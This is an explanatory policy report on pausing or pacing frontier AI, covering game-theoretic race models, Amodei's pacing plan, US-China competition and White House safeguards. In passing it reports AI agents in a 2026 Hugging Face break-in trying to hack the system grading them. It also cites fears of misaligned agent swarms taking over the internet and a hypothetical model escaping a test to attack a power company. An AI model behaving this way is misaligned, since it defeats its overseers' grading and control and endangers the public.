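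Bostrom and Gan also make different assumptions about the danger during a pause. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, an unreleased AI does no harm, whereas in Gan's, a powerful model is dangerous as soon as it exists. In Gan's main scenario, which lasts 18 months, even a pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety makes things worse if it starts after about 16.7 months. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, supports Gan's assumption. Three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario also falls in the last three months, so pausing too early would probably do much less harm than pausing too late. The main argument against pausing early is Bostrom's worry that pauses could be discredited.

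Bostrom's results, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's, do favor a rule that responds to evidence. When Bostrom added safety tests and let the launch date depend on the results, the expected outcome improved in all eight scenarios. In four of them, the average wait also got shorter because good test results allowed an earlier launch.

### What nobody can measure well

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan cites 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover different events and periods, so averaging them would make little sense. In the worked example, a year's delay that removes a tenth of the risk brings a net gain of about 7 percent of the full value if the risk is 75 percent, and a net loss of about half a percent if the risk is 5 percent.

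The productivity of safety research is even harder to estimate. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after a new training method, but nobody knows how much an improvement in those tests reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Better evidence would be valuable even if it only ruled out low productivity. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that can rule out productivity below the assumed level can keep both promises by giving up 4.1 percent of five years' services, instead of the 13 percent it would have to give up if it could rule out only levels below 69 percent.

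The benefits lost each month are uncertain too. About 5 million people die every month, but AI could not have saved all of them. A month's delay in AI could delay cures by a month if a lack of good ideas is holding up new treatments, but it might delay them by much less if the bottleneck is clinical trials. The economic loss is also unclear. Jones assumes 10 percent growth, five times the American average of the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

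## Why do AI companies that want to slow down ask the government to act?

AI companies ask the government to act because a company that slows down alone could lose its market to a rival without making the world much safer. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, supports this reasoning when a company has a lot to gain from winning and would lose little more than profits in a disaster. Companies can sometimes slow down together without a law, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing.

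### What Amodei proposed

The best-known request came on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast." Companies could keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

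Amodei gave two reasons for calling for this now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

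He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Nick Bostrom's view that safety work goes fastest late in development.

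The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's so they could check its training processes and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but outside evaluation does not by itself slow development. The second step includes the limits on speed, and Amodei wrote that parts of it would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

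By November, Amodei (2026) was asking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

### Who agreed, and to what

Within days, Amodei had the support of other AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*). The employees' statement on pacing had grown to 1,386 signatures by mid-September.

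Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed Trump's September accord, which sets a shared direction for AI development but does not limit its speed.

Some of them had taken a similar position before the summer's incidents, so their support for slowing down together was not just a response to September's bad publicity. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

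### The objection that companies can slow themselves

David Sacks objects that companies worried about speed can simply slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this argument as proof that the companies did not mean what they said. Vice President JD Vance made the same point, saying "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNBC on September 29 that he hoped guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *I hope it's voluntary*).

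Sacks is right that no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to train a stronger model next year, and neither needs permission to wait. The companies say they want the government to act because of what their rivals would do in the meantime.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and a disaster would destroy that market. If both slow down, the risk of disaster is 5 percent and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time, but the risk rises to 15 percent. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 25 percent.

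| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 47.5, B 47.5 (risk 5%) | A 17, B 68 (risk 15%) |
| A races | A 68, B 17 (risk 15%) | A 37.5, B 37.5 (risk 25%) |

A company can expect to earn more by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings in 68 instead of 47.5 if the rival paces, and 37.5 instead of 17 if the rival races. So both race, although each could expect to earn 10 more if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that took Sacks's advice while its rival raced would give up more than half of its expected earnings, and the risk would still be 15 percent.

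A fine of more than 20.5 for racing would make pacing the better choice in every case. Companies cannot fine one another, so they would need a government to impose the fine on all of them. This is the simplest explanation of why a company that wants to slow down would ask for a law.

So far, a disaster has meant only that each company loses the market it hoped to win. Suppose each company also suffers a private loss, such as damages or the deaths of people its leaders care about. Racing raises the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points whatever the rival does, so it adds a tenth of that private loss to the company's expected losses, in return for a gain of 20.5. If the private loss is more than about 205, pacing is the better choice even if the rival races.

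A loss of 205 is about twice the value of the whole market, and a court could not collect that much from a company worth less. But an executive who believes AI might kill everyone could easily estimate the loss at more than 205. By this reasoning, such an executive should slow down alone, which makes Sacks's objection stronger than its critics usually acknowledge.

The conclusion depends on how much one company can reduce the risk by itself. If slowing down alone cut the risk from 25 percent to 24 percent instead of to 15 percent, the loss would have to exceed about 2,230. If the rival is more careless, letting it win could raise the risk. Coxon reported that many at Anthropic reason this way.

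The best-known early model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. A disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about how capable each team is.

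### When companies can slow down without a law

Real companies can watch their rivals and change course, so in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment, from a full pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

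The result depends on how dangerous racing is compared with the profit from getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that danger in a single number, the effective hazard. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level cannot keep up a lasting agreement to pace, because either would gain by racing.
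- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can both last, since each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and an unconditional race cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It raises g, and pacing exactly in step with safety then costs a firm less growth.

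In the middle range, both firms would prefer to slow down but can get stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, and even that small loss is enough to deter it. Such firms may need only credible assurance that the other will slow down too, which a government could provide by bringing them together and verifying what they do.

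In this model, firms weigh the danger against their own profits. A risk too small to make a company slow down could still be far too large for everyone else, who would suffer in a disaster without sharing the profits. A binding rule helps most in such cases, because the companies will not slow down on their own.

### Hidden models and mutual suspicion

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a breach of an agreement for months. When Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their theoretical model, they find that a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead in secret, which makes cheating more tempting. At some levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay if they revealed progress before release, which is the best theoretical argument for the first step of Amodei's plan.

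Making it easier for firms to see when a rival has stopped can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm would learn of the other's stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But if they would learn of it faster, each may be tempted to let the other stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can at first eliminate the chance of an early stop, which returns only once detection is fast enough. When they trust each other very little, because each suspects that the other would never stop, the race always ends in disaster.

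These results help explain why *Racing to the Precipice* found that information was dangerous. Teams in its model choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no way to reward restraint. Evaluators are therefore likely to do more good when their reports trigger consequences, such as a penalty or a response the companies have agreed on in advance.

### More than two companies

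*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs over the same period of development as Gan's work on pauses. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives early is more likely to become the commercial leader, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

| Scenario | Length of the period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
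|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, and one nearly stops capability research | | 57% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with no deadline | 69 | 6% |

The common rule is the one that would maximize the labs' combined payoff. Under it, the labs would accept another month's delay for 1/33 of the safety gain that a racing lab would require. This is the prisoner's dilemma on a larger scale, and adding labs makes it worse.

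One lab's restraint cuts the risk from 75 to 57 percent, because its two rivals also slow down somewhat. That is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But by the model's formula, the restrained lab's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from one in three to about 1 percent. A board with a duty to investors would be unlikely to approve that.

In Gan's analysis, the risk would also fall to 33 percent if each lab had to count all the danger its research creates for the industry, as a perfect liability law might require. It would fall to 12 percent if arriving early brought no commercial advantage. Both figures assume a starting risk of 75 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the first change lowers the risk somewhat more than the second. So people who agree that competition is the problem could still reasonably disagree about whether to fix it with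 liability or a speed limit.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan chose a strength of competition that would make three labs race at the assumed speed, so the model is not independent evidence that competition drives the race. The common rule with no deadline would leave only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is much closer to a pause than to the pacing Amodei describes.

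### How people behave in a race

Models like these assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analyzed the actual choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each played a company developing a technology.

In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know when theirs would end. The player who got furthest won 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

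The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The more interesting findings come from analyses the researchers added later, so they need confirmation.

The clearest of these is that players responded to each other. When the two were level and a player had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option next. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After both had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis took first-round choices into account. Among players who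 had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, being further ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

If executives behave like the participants in the experiment, one careless company could make others careless, and visible restraint might spread too. But reckless players risked only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI company might endanger everyone. The participants also had no investors or safety staff to answer to.

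### Would an agreement between companies be legal?

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could easily look like one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back competition in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. The risk of a similar suit explains why AI companies might not simply agree among themselves to slow down. It is not a direct answer to Sacks's objection, because a company faces no antitrust risk by slowing down alone.

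According to Gan, Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, rather than treating them as automatically illegal. Companies would therefore probably face less antitrust risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing on when to train the next one. Gan suggests treating agreements on research pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

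*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. With an exemption, the companies could sign a contract with penalties, but they would decide how strict it was, and customers would have no say. If Congress limited the pace of AI development, the companies would not need to agree on a limit, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

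### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Others besides Sacks suspect it here. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow, a writer critical of large technology companies, and Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

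The companies clearly would benefit from some rules, but that does not show that the rules are bad. In the two-company example, each company gains 10 when a rule makes both pace themselves. The risk of disaster also falls from 25 to 5 percent, so the rule could be good for the public as well.

The design of a speed limit affects who benefits. If the limit applies only to companies at the frontier, those behind can keep going until they catch up, and the leader gives up its advantage, as it does when firms pace themselves in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. If every company must keep to the same rate of improvement, the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Amodei's phrase about limits on the rate of progress could mean either. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a smaller competitor could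 fairly read as a warning that the rule would keep it behind.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is as suspicious of the companies as Sacks is, but wants more government involvement. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. He adds that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and concludes that the industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself.

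### Whether the companies' conduct matches their words

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter about the same article, notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI is open to the same criticism because it began training a much more powerful model two weeks before Altman endorsed a slowdown.

Racing while calling for a slowdown does not show whether a company is sincere, even though it looks like hypocrisy. In the two-company example, a company that wants both to slow down will still race until something makes its rival slow down too, and a company that is bluffing will also race. Steps that require a company to give something up whatever its rivals do are better evidence of its motives.

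Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is one such step, but a limited one. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without that backing cannot stop a company, though they can embarrass it.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He says this helps start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy careful practices because customers and job candidates prefer them. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying in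 the lead speeds up the whole field.

Rewards from customers and recruits could in principle have the same effect as a fine. In the two-company example, they would have to be worth more than 20.5 to a company that paces itself. Amodei is asking Congress for speed limits, which implies that he does not expect such rewards to be enough.

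## Would safeguards let China overtake the United States?

An act of Congress could slow every American AI company but no Chinese ones. Reporting and testing rules are still unlikely to let China overtake the United States, because they would delay American companies by weeks at most and Chinese models are roughly four to nine months behind. A year-long pause might let it do so, depending on how much of China's progress comes from American models and chips.

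### Who makes the argument

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025 and argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by adopting European-style rules. That month House Republicans, led by Speaker Mike Johnson, passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Abiri reports that the ban's supporters warned the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

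Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will be the most powerful.
2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Safeguards would slow American companies down.
4. China would not adopt similar safeguards.
5. So safeguards could give China the lead, and the power that comes with it.

Others besides Republicans have argued this way. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint the members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks. OpenAI warned the government in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", but its chief executive endorsed a slowdown eighteen months later.

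### Does leading in AI decide national power?

Safeguards might let China overtake the United States if AI systems get good enough at building their successors. Progress could then become so fast that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that such a country could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed the efforts. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead.

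The case for skipping safeguards to protect a lead of a few months is strongest if AI improves so fast that those months are decisive. But skipping them would also be most dangerous then, because developers would have the least time to notice that a model was slipping out of their control. If AI spreads more like ordinary software, developers have more time, and a few months' lead is worth much less.

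### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every leading model from 2023 on was American. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those figures seem to end in December 2025. For early 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is also a rough guide to China's position.

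The gap may have widened since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and cited export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Other reports make the race look closer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts it at about 3 percent and calls it the lowest on record. These percentages can't be converted into months of lead, and they shrink when both models score near the top of a test. Abiri cites Stanford's previous index, which found that the gap had already fallen from 9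 to 2 percent by early 2025. If the two editions are comparable, the gap has stopped closing.

The measured gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). These comparisons cover only released models. American companies also have unreleased ones, like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so their real lead could be longer.

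### How much of the lead would safeguards use up?

A reporting law that takes a few hundred hours a year would use up almost none of the US lead over China. A four-week test before each release would cut a seven-month lead in products to about six months. Even if developers had to finish each test before building the next model, it would take about eight tests in a row to use up the seven months, assuming China lost no time to tests of its own.

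Pacing is different because Dario Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than the entire US lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish the progress China makes with its own chips, talent and data from the progress that depends on the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and copying. If much of China's progress depends on the United States, slower American progress would slow China too.

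The table shows how long a seven-month lead would last if both countries now advance at the same speed. The "half" is an invented figure.

| American speed | All of China's progress is homegrown | Half depends on the United States | Half did, but the United States has cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of today's | 28 months | 56 months | The lead grows |
| Half of today's | 14 months | 28 months | The lead stays the same |
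| Full stop | 7 months | 14 months | 14 months |

The United States would find it much easier to keep its lead if it slowed down than if it stopped. At half speed, it could gain 14 months even if China needed no American help. The figures in the table's middle column are probably too favorable at first, because Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models for a while. Copying could help them catch up, but they would need more than that to get ahead.

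Hyams (2026) claims in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that Chinese companies advance mainly at the pace of American ones and own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for guardrails. The computing figure comes from Epoch AI, but nobody has reliably measured how much of China's progress comes from American work.

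### Would China adopt safeguards of its own?

China already has some safeguards that are stricter than American law. A pre-release security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and US federal law requires no equivalent. Hyams also lists Chinese rules on deepfakes and on protecting children, and a court ruling that companies cannot replace workers with AI. In September, the head of China's Ministry of State Security argued that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for more control.

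Most of these rules protect social order, and none limits how fast capabilities grow. A company can obey a deepfake law and still train the largest model it can afford. Chinese standards officials published a framework in September 2025 that lists loss of human control among AI's risks, but it is not binding.

Whether China is racing toward superintelligence at all is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on doing so. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits that view, since it concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute points to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The institute concluded that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues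 (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

The claim that China would not match American safeguards is too strong when applied to safety testing. No one has tested whether China would also agree to slow AI development, because no American government has yet offered to slow down if China does.

### Could racing make both countries less safe?

Abiri argues that dropping safeguards does not make a country more secure. Without rules, he says, cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda become easier in the near term, biological weapons later come within reach of small groups, and companies eventually deploy systems that nobody can control. He adds that a country gains little by giving up safety for speed, because rivals catch up within months.

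His key assumption is that AI capabilities spread quickly whatever governments do, which creates a problem for his own remedy. If an American model's abilities appear in a Chinese open-weight model six months later, a safeguard on the American model only delays the danger by about six months. That time could still be useful, for example for improving the screening of DNA orders, but lasting protection would need China's cooperation.

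Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose an AI race, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI altogether. They note that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they would win a war. A government that feared a rival's breakthrough might also attack early, or let AI make nuclear decisions to save time. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch.

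Their advice to avoid provoking a race works only if China is not already set on racing. The best objection is that China may be holding back because it lacks chips. If so, American restraint would not stop China from racing once it had enough chips, and the United States would have given up part of its lead for nothing. This objection does not undermine their point about loss of control, since a country that won the race carelessly would endanger its own people too.

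### When would a moratorium suit both countries?

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends on the capability gap between the countries, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built, and how bad a loss of control would be.

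A simplified version with invented odds shows how this works. Two equal countries each choose to race or pause. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe harms both countries by an amount C. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

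If both countries pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.5. A country that breaks the pause has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.8 × 0.15 × C, or 0.68 − 0.12C, so keeping the pause is better when C is above 1.5. If the rival is already racing, pausing gives 0.2 − 0.12C and racing gives 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when C is above 7.5.

| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | What the countries do |
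|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Both race |
| 1.5 to 7.5 | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they do not |
| Above 7.5 | Both pause, even without trust |

Restraint is easier when winning brings less of an advantage over losing. If the loser gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the two thresholds fall to 0.75 and about 5. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would presumably put C far above both.

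The main assumption is that governments see the danger this way. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and surveys as signs of rising concern, including a survey finding that 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But polls of Americans are little evidence of Xi Jinping's view, and Trump has dismissed the danger as a hoax. The model also treats a pause as a clear choice, whereas a real government could announce one and keep training in secret.

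When the two countries in the model are unequal, the leader can pause because it is worried while the country behind it races because it is less worried and sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and it closely resembles what Trump and Cruz fear. To avoid it, the leader would have to persuade its rival that the danger is real, or make catching up much harder.

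### Chips, stolen models and copying

Export controls are meant to make it harder for China to catch up by denying it the best chips for training AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get, and only with a license. On November 16 the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips in data centers abroad, where they can rent computing power. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

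Controls like these can appeal both to people who want to win the race and to people who want time for a pause, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin. The administration has been less consistent. Hyams notes that the officials warning of a race had reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China.

But controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to do so, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls could allow more than enough time for the slowdown Amodei wants.

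Chip controls do little good if someone steals the finished model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Developers would have to spend money and give up some convenience to secure weights better, but a theft could erase the entire US lead overnight, so supporters of the race should want this safeguard more than anyone.

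In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, without needing to steal the stronger model's weights. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to fix. American companies can check who their customers are and block accounts that collect answers in bulk. But they cannot easily stop distillation altogether while they sell access to millions of people, because a determined copier can spread its questions over many accounts.

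In the table on slowing down, cutting off American help is most useful when the United States slows down but doesn't stop. This is the idea behind what tilmanr and Schaeffer call a "domestic-first" plan, in which American companies pace themselves even without a deal with China.

### What the talks with China have produced

An agreement would address the problem more directly, because a test that both countries require gives neither an advantage. On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026). Four days later, the Democratic and Republican co-chairs of the House's Problem Solvers Caucus joined its AI working group in urging Trump to seek more coordination with China on testing and incident reporting (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026).

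Trump and Xi met at the White House that same day. Xi said AI must stay "always under human control", while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither country agreed to test its models or slow AI development.

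An incident channel could still prevent one kind of war that Rendall and colleagues worry about. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could correct that, provided it reached someone who could act on it. As of November 17, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

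Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

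Bessent says the agreement on military AI is compatible with competition, and that an American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A former Chinese official told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once, which suggests any agreement on testing would also come slowly.

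## How has the White House tried to combine speed with safeguards?

Presidents Biden and Trump both relied mainly on voluntary promises from AI companies. Biden added one legal requirement, that companies share safety test results with the government, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Yet in June 2026 Trump's administration forced two frontier models offline and got OpenAI to hold back a third, steps the Biden administration had never taken.

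| Measure | What it asked of companies | Who checked | What happened on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments (Biden, 2023) | Testing before release | The companies, with some outside experts | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Reports on the largest models, including test results | The companies ran the tests and the government got the results | Possible legal penalties for not reporting, none for a bad result |
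| Testing agreements (both, from 2024) | Access to new models before and after release | The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) | Up to 30 days' early access, if the company agrees | The National Security Agency and others | Nothing under the order itself |
| Export directive to Anthropic (Trump, 2026) | No access for foreign nationals | The Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
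| Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump, 2026) | Internal controls and three layers of checks | An auditor that the company hires | Nothing |

### Biden's promises and his one binding duty

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* added that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that companies faced no punishment for breaking the commitments.

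Executive Order 14110 followed on October 30, 2023. Most of it told federal agencies what to do, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying mainly to the government. But developers of the largest models had to report on their training runs and share their safety test results. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order gave the government no power to block a model, so a developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model.

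Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, while the Commerce Department was still working on a permanent reporting rule. The order had lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue an executive order, or cancel a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress.

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Trump kept the office that tested AI models. The Biden administration had announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

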